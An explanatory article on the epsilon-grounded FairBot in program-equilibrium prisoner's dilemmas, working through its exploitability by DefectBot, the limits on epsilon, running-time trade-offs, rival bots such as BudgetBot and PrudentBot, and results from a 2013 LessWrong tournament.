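# The exploitability cost of ε-grounding in Oesterheld's robust program equilibrium

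## How a program can cooperate by simulating its opponent

The ε-grounded FairBot is a short program that plays the one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another program whose source code it can read. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting action. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) as a way for two independently written programs to cooperate in a game where both players defect under standard theory. The chance of cooperating without a simulation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. It also lets a program that always defects exploit the bot, to an extent that depends on ε.

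### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld describes a convenient version in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan's February 2026 podcast interview with him. Each player either gives 3 to the other, which is cooperating, or takes 1 for herself, which is defecting. If both give, each gets 3 (labeled R in game theory). If both take, each gets 1 (P). If one takes while the other gives, the taker gets 4 (T) and the giver gets 0 (S).

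| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 4 | P = 1 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more in either column, so it "strictly dominates" cooperation, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing her own choice alone. Both players get 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. If they played repeatedly, fear of retaliation might keep them cooperating, but a one-shot game has no next round.

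In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs either cooperate or defect, and the two outputs determine the payoffs from the same table. One program's action can therefore depend on the other program's code. Without this, handing the choice to a program would make no difference, since a program that always defects would still do better than one that always cooperates. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player gains by submitting a different program. Oesterheld studies such games because AI systems may come to play them. For instance, a charity could publish the code of the system that decides its donations, and other donors' systems could read it.

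A program that never halts produces no action, so the rules must either exclude such programs or assign them a default action, such as defection. Many of the interesting programs also refer to their own source code. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives each program access to its own text, but notes that a programmer could instead write a quine, a program that reproduces its own source.

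Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 all described the same solution, a program that cooperates if the opponent's code equals its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submits any other program meets defection and earns at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz showed that programs of this type can enforce any pair of expected payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least what she could secure against an opponent set on punishing her, which in this game is 1. For example, one player might cooperate 60% of the time and the other always. The first then averages 3.4 and the second 1.8, and the second accepts this because any other program would earn her at most 1.

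The copy-matching program is fragile because it compares text. Suppose one programmer types an extra space, or writes "if the codes differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The two programs express the same policy, but the comparison fails, so both defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider the case where they cannot, and someone from a different community writes a slightly different version. The problem gets worse for programs that do more than play a single prisoner's dilemma, because there is more text to match.

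Later researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the opponent's program does, however it is written. They call such programs robust, though the word has no agreed formal definition here. Oesterheld concedes that the "robust program equilibrium" of his title is an intuitive notion rather than a solution concept in its own right. Some robust programs search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. The ε-grounded FairBot instead runs the opponent's program to see whether it cooperates.

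### Running the opponent

The simplest program of this kind has one line. Write *opponent(X)* for the action that the opponent's program outputs when it plays against X:

```
return opponent(this program)
```

This program cooperates against a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. It would also work well for a player who had to submit first. The second player would know that the program will match her move, so she would choose mutual cooperation, which gives her 3, over mutual defection, which gives her 1.

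When both players submit this program, neither copy ever outputs an action. The first runs the second to determine its action, the second runs the first for the same reason, and the simulations continue forever. The same happens whenever both programs begin by running each other, whatever else they contain.

Besides the regress, the program has a second defect. Even if we could skip the endless calls and assign the program a consistent answer, its code would not determine whether it cooperates with its copy. Let x be the probability that it does. Since the program does whatever the copy does, the only condition on x is x = x, which every number satisfies. "Both cooperate" and "both defect" therefore fit the code equally well.

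The ε-grounded FairBot repairs both faults with one random event:

```
with probability ε:
    return Cooperate
return opponent(this program)
```

Suppose ε = 0.1 and Alice and Bob both submit this program. Each call draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates without simulating the opponent if the number is below 0.1. One possible run of Alice's program looks like this.

| Call | Whose program | Draw | What the call does | What it returns |
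|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the actual match) | Alice's | 0.62 | runs Bob's program | Cooperate, copied from call 2 |
| 2 | Bob's | 0.35 | runs Alice's program | Cooperate, copied from call 3 |
| 3 | Alice's | 0.81 | runs Bob's program | Cooperate, copied from call 4 |
| 4 | Bob's | 0.04 | cooperates blindly | Cooperate |

The calls run down the table, and the answers return up it. Bob's program produces its actual move through a separate chain of calls with its own random draws. Whether that chain stops at its first call or its twentieth, the last call also cooperates without simulating anything, and the calls above it copy that move.

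Each call stops the chain with probability ε, so the chance that a chain is still going after n calls is (1−ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, that is about 35% after ten calls, 0.5% after fifty and 3 in 100,000 after a hundred. The chance approaches zero as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. A smaller ε makes the chains longer and the program slower. The two players need not pick the same ε. According to Oesterheld's 2022 note, one of them can set it to zero as long as the other does not, because every second call still has a chance of ending the chain.

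It is easy to misread the code as a program that cooperates with probability ε. Against its own copy it cooperates always. The value of ε affects how soon the chain ends and has no bearing on what the chain returns, because the only action that the code itself can originate is cooperation. The word "Defect" does not occur in it, so a defection can enter only from the opponent's side. The algebra agrees. The program cooperates blindly with probability ε and otherwise does what its copy does, which gives

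x = ε + (1−ε)x,

and hence εx = ε, so x = 1 for every ε above zero. Where the one-line program left x open, the smallest positive ε pins it down. The choice of blind move matters just as much: with "Defect" in the second line the equation becomes x = (1−ε)x, whose only solution is x = 0, and two copies would defect against each other every time.

The ε-grounded FairBot never compares program texts, so an extra space in its opponent's code does not affect it. If an opponent cooperates with it with probability q, it cooperates in return with probability ε + (1−ε)q, which is close to q when ε is small. It may not match the opponent's actual move, because an opponent that randomises makes new draws in the simulation, and these can differ from its draws in the match. But a player who defects more often still meets more defection in return, and when ε is small enough, this makes two ε-grounded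 FairBots a program equilibrium.

The idea predates Oesterheld's paper. In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a tournament on the discussion forum LessWrong for prisoner's dilemma programs that could read each other's code. One commenter posted pseudocode for a "MimicBot" that cooperated outright with a small probability ε and otherwise ran its opponent and copied the result. Jessica Taylor later described a similar program, "NicerBot", which uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that reports how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the same oracle. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. The oracle removes the nested calls, but NicerBot still needs ε, because without it the condition on x would again be x = x. Oesterheld's paper cites Taylor's version, and its own contribution was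 to connect the program to the theory of repeated games.

### Tit for tat inside a single move

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet repeatedly, the tit for tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld argues that the ε-grounded FairBot does much the same within a one-shot game. Its blind move corresponds to tit for tat's first move, and the result of its simulation corresponds to the opponent's previous move.

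The table of the match between Alice and Bob, read from the bottom, shows how the calls correspond to rounds of a repeated game. Call 4 is round one, in which Bob's program opens with cooperation. Alice's program copies that move in round two, Bob's copies hers in round three, and Alice's program makes the move that counts in round four. Half of the moves of a normal repeated game are missing, including Alice's opening. They could not have influenced the result, because Alice's move in round four depends only on Bob's in round three, which depends only on Alice's in round two, which depends only on Bob's in round one.

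The number of simulated rounds is random. When two of these programs with the same ε play each other, the actual move is the round-t move with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹. For ε = 0.1, the probabilities for rounds one, two and three are 10%, 9% and 8.1%. Earlier rounds thus weigh more than later ones, as in a repeated game whose players discount the future.

Simulation also lets a program retaliate in a game with only one round. A program that defects in the actual match also defects in the simulation, because the simulation runs the same code on the same input, and nothing in that input marks it as a simulation. The ε-grounded FairBot can therefore respond to a defection before it happens in the actual match.

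Nothing in the construction is special to tit for tat. Take any strategy for a repeated two-player game that consists of an opening move and a rule for replying to the opponent's last move, and put the two parts where "Cooperate" and the copying stood:

```
with probability ε:
    return opening move
return reply(opponent(this program))
```

Oesterheld calls this the ε-grounded πBot, where π is the strategy. If π opens with cooperation and then imitates the opponent's move, the program is the ε-grounded FairBot again. In a game that allows degrees of cooperation, π might instead reply slightly more cooperatively than the opponent's move, which could gradually bring both sides to a better outcome.

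Many familiar strategies do not fit this format. In the interview, Filan raised one that keeps its previous move if the opponent has just cooperated and switches if the opponent has just defected. This strategy depends on its own last move, but the simulation supplies only the opponent's. A strategy that defects forever after a single defection does not fit either, because it depends on the whole history. Oesterheld agreed that the format is "very restrictive". Cooper and colleagues later extended it to longer histories and to more than two players.

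For the strategies that fit, Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy it is based on, including its weaknesses. Tit for tat cooperates only in the first round against a player who always defects, so the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε against a program that always defects.

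## What DefectBot gains, and when defecting pays

DefectBot, the program that defects whoever the opponent is, never simulates anything, so its match with the ε-grounded FairBot is short. With probability ε the bot cooperates blindly, and then the bot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 4. Otherwise the bot runs DefectBot, copies its defection, and each side gets 1. On average the bot earns

ε × 0 + (1−ε) × 1 = 1−ε,

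and DefectBot earns

ε × 4 + (1−ε) × 1 = 1+3ε.

### Three measures of the cost

If both programs always defected, each player would get 1. Against DefectBot, the ε-grounded bot gets ε less than that and DefectBot gets 3ε more, so the gap between their payoffs is 4ε. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the bot loses ε(P−S), DefectBot gains ε(T−P), and the gap is ε(T−S).

| ε | Bot's payoff | DefectBot's payoff | Own loss | Defector's gain | Payoff gap |
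|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The bot's own loss is the relevant measure for a player deciding whether to submit the bot or DefectBot, because it is how much less she gets by submitting the bot if her opponent defects. The payoff gap matters more in a contest where players want to finish ahead of each other. All three measures are averages. In a single match at ε = 0.05, the bot has a 19 in 20 chance of losing nothing and a 1 in 20 chance of getting 0 while DefectBot gets 4.

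These measures all leave out the payoff that the player behind DefectBot could have received by submitting a program that cooperates. The ε-grounded bot would then have cooperated too, giving her 3. At ε = 0.05 she gets 1.15, which is 0.15 more than from mutual defection but 1.85 less than from mutual cooperation. Even at ε = 0.2 she gets only 1.60, little more than half the cooperative payoff. So a player who wants a high payoff has no reason to exploit the ε-grounded bot, even though it is exploitable.

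DefectBots may still turn up because some programmers misunderstand the game or write careless code. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of the programs in a tournament would fundamentally not work. Some of those would defect against everyone, and the ε-grounded bot would be exploited with probability ε each time it played one.

### How large ε can be

If ε is large enough, DefectBot earns more than it would from mutual cooperation. At ε = 0.8, for example, it earns 3.4 instead of 3. To find the threshold for ε, we have to consider every program the opponent might submit, but we can describe each one by a single number, the probability q that it cooperates with the bot. As before, the bot cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)q.

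The opponent gets 3 whenever the bot cooperates, and takes another 1 whenever she defects. Her average payoff is

3[ε + (1−ε)q] + (1−q) = 1 + 3ε + q(2−3ε).

The opponent gets DefectBot's payoff of 1+3ε at q = 0 and 3 at q = 1. The payoff is linear in q, so no mixture beats the better of these two. Full cooperation is best as long as the difference, 3 − (1+3ε) = 2−3ε, is not negative, which means ε ≤ 2/3. By cooperating, the opponent gives up 1 but raises the chance that the bot gives her 3 from ε to 1. That increase is worth 3(1−ε), which is at least 1 until ε passes 2/3.

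Oesterheld states the same limit in his 2022 note. Two ε-grounded FairBots, each with its own ε, form a program equilibrium if neither value exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above zero. Each player's ε limits what the other can gain. If Alice's ε is 0.8, Bob does better by switching to DefectBot, whatever his own ε was. The calculation depends on the opponent's program only through q, so it also applies to an opponent that searches for proofs. The note's main theorem, which pairs ε-grounded FairBot with several proof-based programs, therefore has the same limit of 2/3.

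The incentive to cooperate weakens well before ε reaches 2/3. Switching from full cooperation to DefectBot lowers the opponent's payoff by 2−3ε, which is 1.97 at ε = 0.01, 1.4 at ε = 0.2 and 0.5 at ε = 0.5. At exactly 2/3, she gets 3 whatever she does, while the bot's payoff ranges from 3 down to 1/3 depending on her choice. The pair is still an equilibrium, but only because she is indifferent. Stricter programs such as PrudentBot may also defect against the bot at a much smaller ε.

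### When a little defection pays more than a lot

The limit of 2/3 belongs to the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. We can extend the calculation to any prisoner's dilemma by looking at how often the opponent defects. Let d = 1−q be that probability. Compared with R, the payoff from full cooperation, her average gain is

d × [(T−R) − (1−ε)(R−S) − (1−ε)(T+S−R−P)d].

The first term in the brackets is what she gains by defecting while the bot cooperates. The second is what she loses when the bot retaliates. For each defection in the match there is, on average, one in the bot's simulations, which the bot copies with probability 1−ε. If she is cooperating at the time, she gets S instead of R. The last term corrects for matches in which both defect at once.

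The expression in brackets is a straight line in d. If it is zero or negative at both ends, it is never positive in between, and no program gains by defecting. At d = 1 the opponent is DefectBot, and the condition becomes ε ≤ (R−P)/(T−P). As d approaches 0, she defects only rarely, and the condition becomes ε ≤ 1 − (T−R)/(R−S). Both must hold, so the limit is

ε ≤ min[(R−P)/(T−P), 1 − (T−R)/(R−S)].

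With payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, both conditions give 2/3 because each player's move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. Cooper and colleagues call this property additive separability. It makes the correction term zero, so a program that defects a little gains or loses in proportion to what a program that always defects would gain or lose.

Much of the literature on the iterated prisoner's dilemma uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead. With these payoffs, DefectBot gains only if ε is above 1/2, but a program that defects occasionally gains if ε is above 1/3. Suppose ε = 0.4. DefectBot earns 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, less than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. If the opponent instead cooperates 90% of the time, the bot cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94, and the four possible outcomes are as follows.

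| Opponent | Bot | Probability | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.846 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.094 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.054 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.006 | 1 |

Her average payoff is about 3.01, slightly more than she would get from mutual cooperation. When she defects, the bot is nearly always cooperating, so she gains 2. Retaliation lowers her payoff by 3 but follows only 60% of the time, which averages 1.8 per defection. If she defects more often, more of her defections coincide with the bot's, and she gets only 1 in those matches. She does best by defecting one time in six, which gives her an average of about 3.02.

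That is a tiny reward, but it means two copies of the bot are no longer an equilibrium. The bot's owner also loses much more than the opponent gains. Against the program that defects one time in six, the bot earns about 2.68 instead of 3.

DefectBot is still the worst opponent for the bot's owner, who gets only 0.6 from that match. It also produces the largest payoff gap, because the gap against an opponent that defects with probability d is ε(T−S)d. At ε = 0.4, the gap is 2 against DefectBot and 0.2 against the program that defects 10% of the time. But a player who only wants a high payoff would not submit DefectBot here, and she might well submit the 10% defector. Testing the bot only against DefectBot would miss that the 10% defector breaks the equilibrium.

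In other games DefectBot is the first to profit as ε rises. If mutual defection gives 2 and the other payoffs are 4, 3 and 0, DefectBot gains once ε passes 1/2, and the occasional defector only once it passes 2/3. In some games an occasional defector profits however small ε is. With payoffs 7, 3, 1 and 0, for example, it gains 4 by defecting against a cooperating bot and loses only 3 from retaliation, even if retaliation is certain. Studies of the iterated prisoner's dilemma usually exclude such games by requiring that 2R exceed T+S.

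### Exploitability as one lost round

The general limit restates an old result about tit for tat. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod gave the condition under which no other strategy can do better against tit for tat than tit for tat itself. The chance w of another round must be at least as large as both (T−R)/(T−P) and (T−R)/(R−S). Replacing w with 1−ε and rearranging gives the two limits on ε. In the repeated game, a w at least as large as the first ratio deters a player from always defecting, and one at least as large as the second deters her from alternating between defection and cooperation. In the program game, the occasional defector corresponds to the alternating player.

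The payoffs correspond as well. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for their generalised programs, which read shared random numbers, a player's expected payoff is ε times her expected total in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The same calculation works for DefectBot and the simpler bot. At ε = 0.05, the repeated game lasts 20 rounds on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat collects 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 23, while tit for tat averages 19. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 1.15 and 0.95, the payoffs in the first table.

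In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld defines exploitability as how much more the opponent can get than the player who uses the strategy, which is the payoff gap. He calls tit for tat "very slightly exploitable, but not very much" because it loses only the first round, and he says the ε-grounded FairBot is equally exploitable.

Whether "very slightly" is fair depends on ε. On average, the bot loses one round in a hundred at ε = 0.01 and one in five at ε = 0.2. Players in a repeated game usually can't choose how many rounds follow the first, but the bot's programmer makes the equivalent choice when she picks ε. The only drawback of a smaller ε is a longer running time.

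### Why the blind move has to be cooperation

The program could avoid the loss by defecting blindly instead. It would then always defect against DefectBot and get exactly 1, but two copies of it would also defect against each other every time. At ε = 0.05, the change raises a player's payoff by 0.05 against DefectBot but lowers it by 2 against a copy of her own program.

The two copies are not even in equilibrium. The program cooperates only when it copies a cooperating opponent, but it still copies most of the time. A player who submitted CooperateBot against it would therefore earn 3(1−ε), or 2.85 at ε = 0.05, compared with the 1 she gets by submitting a copy.

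Choosing the blind move at random doesn't help either. Suppose the bot's blind move is cooperation with probability c. If x is the probability that it cooperates with its copy, then

x = εc + (1−ε)x,

and so x = c. Two copies cooperate exactly as often as the blind move does, however rarely the bot uses it. Lowering c from 1 to 0.9 at ε = 0.05 reduces the own loss from 0.05 to 0.045, but it also reduces the payoff against a copy from 3 to 2.8.

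A player also can't rely on the other program to cooperate blindly. Suppose one program's blind move is to cooperate, the other's is to defect, and both use ε = 0.05. Each chain of simulations then ends in either blind move with nearly equal probability. The first program cooperates about 51% of the time and the second about 49%, and each player earns about 2.

Proof-based programs have a similar asymmetry. The proof-based FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with its copy. Oesterheld points out to Filan that the same reasoning works whatever the two actions are called, so if we swap them and the program looks for a proof of defection and otherwise cooperates, two copies defect. He says the programmer has to "try the good thing first". FairBot, though, defects when it fails to prove that its opponent cooperates, so DefectBot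 gains nothing from it.

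## Choosing ε: running time, time limits and suspicious opponents

A programmer who cared only about DefectBot would set ε to one in a billion. Her loss would be almost zero, and two copies of her program would still cooperate in theory, but they would need about a billion nested calls to do it. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) says the blind move exists "so that mutual simulation terminates". If the program has a time limit, the simulation must also terminate within that limit.

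### How long two copies take

Each call ends the chain with probability ε, so a chain has 1/ε calls on average, or 100 at ε = 0.01 and 20 at ε = 0.05. Some chains run far longer than average, and these are the ones that can exceed a time limit.

| ε | Average calls | Chance of no halt after 100 draws | Draws needed to halt 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% | 4,603 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 459 |
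| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 5 | almost zero | 21 |

Suppose there is time for 100 draws and the programmer wants the chain to finish 99% of the time. She needs (1−ε)¹⁰⁰ to be at most 0.01, which means an ε of about 0.045. For other limits, the required ε is about 4.6 divided by the number of draws. Time for 1,000 draws allows an ε of about 0.0046, so a computer ten times faster cuts the loss to DefectBot by a factor of about ten.

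The right margin of safety depends on the penalty for running late. Filan describes a tournament on the prediction market site Manifold that disqualified any program that ran too long. At ε = 0.045 and with time for 100 draws, a program that plays 20 copies of itself has an 18% chance of overrunning at least once. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an ε of about 0.073.

Games with more than two players need a much larger ε. With two opponents to simulate, each call makes 2(1−ε) further calls on average, so the calls die out only if ε is at least 1/2, which means the program acts without simulating anyone at least half the time. Even with two players, programs that look back more than one round can have an infinite average running time. Cooper and colleagues prove this for their generalised programs when both players' ε is below 1/2, although the programs still halt with probability 1. The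 number of simulations at least doubles with each extra round, which outweighs the falling chance that the extra round occurs. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse their results, the average running time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

Filan finds even the simple bot's calls wasteful. Two proof-based programs always need the same time to find their proof, whereas two ε-grounded FairBots keep calling each other for longer the smaller ε is. Oesterheld largely agrees, but says a clever compiler could skip most of the work. It could detect that the opponent is another ε-grounded FairBot, that every chain of calls between them ends in cooperation, and that all the earlier calls copy this result, and then output "cooperate" without making the calls. For programs built on other strategies, it could draw the number of rounds at random and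 apply the two players' rules that many times.

This would not bring back the fragility of the copy-matching program, because the bot can still run the simulation in full if the compiler fails to recognise an oddly written copy. But a player can only speed up her own simulations, so her opponent may still run her program the slow way.

### Opponents with a clock

A forum post from 2026, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, contains a program called BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for at most one second:

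```
for up to one second:
    return opponent(this program)
if time runs out:
    return Defect
```

BudgetBot cooperates if it determines in time that its opponent cooperates with it. It has no blind move, so when it plays the ε-grounded FairBot, only FairBot's draws can end the chain. If one second is enough for 100 calls, about 50 of them include such a draw. The post notes only that BudgetBot can time out against FairBot, but assuming a limit of 100 calls lets us calculate how often this happens.

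| ε | Chance that BudgetBot times out | Bot's payoff against BudgetBot | Bot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95% | 1.10 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 61% | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 2.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | almost zero | 3.00 | 0.80 |

When the chain is too long, the bot usually defects as well, because the BudgetBot it simulates also runs out of time. Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore raises the owner's payoff by 0.04 against DefectBot and lowers it by 1.06 against BudgetBot. The smaller value is better for her only if she expects more than 26 DefectBots for every BudgetBot.

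Alex Mennen's 2013 LessWrong tournament allowed each program ten seconds. According to a comment on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, several entries that simulated their opponents also ran a timer and defected if the simulation took too long.

One reader of the BudgetBot post suggests giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, or "gas", which it can share with the simulations it starts. This might seem to make ε unnecessary, because a program could simulate its opponent while it had plenty of gas and cooperate without simulating only when it had almost none. DefectBot would then gain nothing, since the program would always have enough gas in the actual match to simulate it.

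An opponent could use the amount of gas left to distinguish the actual match from a simulation. It could defect with a full allotment and cooperate with anything less. The program would simulate it with less gas, and the simulation would return cooperation, so the program would cooperate with an opponent that defects. Cooperation in a repeated game unravels in the same way if the players know which round is the last. Stopping at random with probability ε avoids this, because a simulated program cannot determine how many rounds come after it.

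### PrudentBot's threshold

Time limits are a reason to choose a larger ε, but PrudentBot, a proof-based program that Mihaly Barasz and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a reason to choose a smaller one. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. The second requirement lets it exploit CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone.

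An ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so it would fail a test that required opponents to always defect against DefectBot. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld therefore gives PrudentBot an adjustable threshold θ and requires only that the opponent provably defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ.

The bot defects against DefectBot with probability exactly 1−ε. If θ is higher than that, PrudentBot would have to prove something false to cooperate, which a consistent proof system cannot do, so it defects. The bot then averages 1−ε, as it does against DefectBot. At ε = 0.05 it gets 0.95 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. This loss of 2.05 is 41 times the 0.05 it loses to DefectBot.

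If θ is at most 1−ε, PrudentBot can find the proof, and the two programs cooperate. The proof about DefectBot is elementary. If ε = 1/16, for example, the bot can read four random bits and cooperate blindly only if all four are zero. PrudentBot then has to verify that the other 15 combinations lead to defection.

The note is inconsistent about what happens when θ equals 1−ε. According to Proposition 10, PrudentBot defects, but the proposition's proof shows that it defects only when θ is above 1−ε and cooperates otherwise, which agrees with the note's main theorem. The proof is right, because PrudentBot requires a probability of *at least* θ. The two programs therefore cooperate at θ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05.

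Shrinking ε doesn't help against a PrudentBot with θ = 1. Even at ε = one in a million, the ε-grounded bot fails PrudentBot's test and gets about 1 instead of 3. PrudentBot's owner has to lower θ, and she has good reason to, since at ε = 0.05 the strict threshold leaves her with 1.15 instead of 3. Even θ = 1/3 would exclude CooperateBot, which never defects against DefectBot, while admitting every ε up to the equilibrium limit of 2/3. She would lose only the chance to exploit programs that are often, but not always, lenient towards DefectBot.

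The two players choose their values of ε separately, however, and may choose badly. If Alice expects PrudentBots with θ = 0.99, she needs an ε of 0.01 or less. If she also has time for only 100 draws, she needs an ε of 0.045 or more to finish reliably against her own copy. No ε meets both requirements, so she has to decide which opponent is more likely.

### How many DefectBots it takes

Oesterheld's note does not calculate how the ε-grounded FairBot would do in a mixed population, but the payoffs make it easy to infer. Let a share p of the programs be DefectBots, and let the rest be ε-grounded FairBots with the same ε. On average, a bot gets

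p(1−ε) + 3(1−p),

and a DefectBot gets

p + (1−p)(1+3ε).

The bot outscores DefectBot on average as long as p, the share of DefectBots in the population, is below (2−3ε)/(2−2ε). This limit is about 97% at ε = 0.05 and still 87.5% at ε = 0.2. With equal numbers of each and ε = 0.05, the bot averages 1.98 and DefectBot 1.08. Against a DefectBot, the bot scores 0.05 less than another DefectBot would, but against a copy of itself it scores 1.85 more, so a few cooperative partners make up for many defectors.

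The bots need a much larger share of the population to come out ahead against strict PrudentBots (θ = 1) than against DefectBots. Strict PrudentBots cooperate with each other, so in a population of the two, each kind does well only against its own kind. At ε = 0.05, the bots must make up more than about 53% of the population. For someone deciding whether to submit the bot, a sizeable minority of strict PrudentBots therefore matters more than a large majority of DefectBots.

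### Who should supply the ε

Only one of two ε-grounded FairBots needs an ε above zero. Oesterheld's note takes this result from his earlier paper and does not discuss which player that should be, but the result implies a free-rider problem. If Alice and Bob both use ε = 0.05, Alice can lower hers to zero. Their programs still cooperate, and Alice now loses nothing against a DefectBot, while Bob still loses 0.05. The chains also grow from about 20 calls to about 40, because only Bob's draws can end them. To shorten them to 20 again, Bob would have to raise his ε to almost 0.1, which would nearly double his loss.

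Bob would also like to leave the job to Alice. If each relies on the other, both programs have an ε of zero and simulate each other forever. If the rules treat this as defection, both players get 1 instead of 3.

If Alice faces only DefectBots and other bots, free-riding by setting ε to zero is a poor gamble. Suppose one in ten of her opponents is a DefectBot. Using ε = 0.05 instead of zero then lowers her payoff by an average of 0.005 per match, but raises it by 2 whenever her opponent has set ε to zero. She therefore does better with ε = 0.05 if more than one opponent in 400 has set ε to zero.

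Strict PrudentBots make free-riding more tempting. The note's argument that PrudentBot cooperates also holds when ε is zero, and a program with no blind move always defects against DefectBot. It would therefore get 3 from a PrudentBot with θ = 1, while the version with ε = 0.05 gets 0.95. If Alice expects to meet more of these PrudentBots than programs with ε = 0, she does better without a blind move. Everyone who shares her expectations does too, and their programs would then fail to halt against each other.

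### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Against CooperateBot, the ε-grounded FairBot gets 3 and DefectBot gets 4. This difference does not depend on ε, because the ε-grounded FairBot copies its opponent and so would cooperate with CooperateBot however small ε was.

Filan thinks this is a real weakness. He says that most things in the world are not strategic agents, and that a program that treats a water bottle as a potential partner will make bad choices. Entrants in real tournaments also write careless programs, which a good program should exploit.

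Oesterheld is less sure because, for example, the opponent's owner might have picked CooperateBot at random from a list of programs. The second program on the list cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with those who cooperate with the second, and so on. A player who defects against CooperateBot gains 1 if she meets it, but gets at most 1 instead of 3 if she meets the second program. Oesterheld would suspect something of this kind when the opponent's author knows the literature. He also points out that people regard tit for tat as a reasonable strategy even though it cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

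He concedes that in an actual tournament, where few people would submit such a list, it is mostly right to exploit CooperateBots. But they are hard to recognise. In a repeated game, a player can defect once and see whether the other side retaliates. A program in a one-shot game would have to work out what its opponent would do if the program defected, even though it may not defect, and it is hard to say what that hypothetical means for a fixed piece of code.

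PrudentBot avoids the question by checking how the opponent treats DefectBot. Oesterheld calls this "hacky", because an opponent's leniency towards DefectBot does not show how it would respond to PrudentBot's own defection. Simulating the opponent against a simple test program is also unreliable, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* illustrates, because the opponent can read the test program's code and behave well in the test but differently in the match.

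A programmer could also add a line to the ε-grounded FairBot that makes it defect against any program that never reads its opponent's code. This check would catch the simplest CooperateBots but miss those that read the code and then ignore it. Oesterheld would consider such additions for winning a tournament, though he finds them unsatisfying.

### What programmers have submitted

Mennen's tournament gives some idea of what opponents are like in practice. Each of the 21 programs played every other program once. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponent's code and chose at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time. Three other programs always cooperated. One entrant explained the choice to submit such a program in a comment on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. The discussion beforehand had been mostly about enforcing cooperation, so the entrant expected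 the other programs to cooperate with a CooperateBot and perhaps fail to cooperate with each other.

Each pair played only one match, so luck had a large influence on the scores. The three CooperateBots, which always cooperated, scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner fell to third place. The new leader cooperated with the CooperateBots, and against everyone else waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that simulated it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and score 0 instead of 1. The leader's programmer expected to get only 1 point from such opponents anyway, and wanted to lower their scores. Lowering opponents' scores makes sense in a contest for first place, but not for a player who cares only about her own payoff.

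A variant of MimicBot, the forum's forerunner of the ε-grounded FairBot, came second in the reruns. Its author had expected many other MimicBots and a lot of mutual cooperation, and had added a check meant to make the program defect against opponents that did not seriously simulate theirs. In the original tournament, it defected in every match.

The tournament is weak evidence about how common each kind of program would be elsewhere. It was small, it rewarded entrants for their rank, and it required them to write in Scheme, which many of them did not know well. But it shows that people who know they are playing a program game may still submit programs that make no use of the opponent's program.

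Against such programs, the ε-grounded FairBot loses more by copying than by its blind move. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, DefectBot averages 1.60 against an opponent that defects at random 80% of the time, while the ε-grounded FairBot averages 1.36 at ε = 0.05. Of the 0.24 difference, 0.04 comes from ε and 0.20 comes from copying the opponent's occasional cooperation, which would have happened even if the bot had always defected.

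## Simulation, proof and shared randomness as options for AI agents

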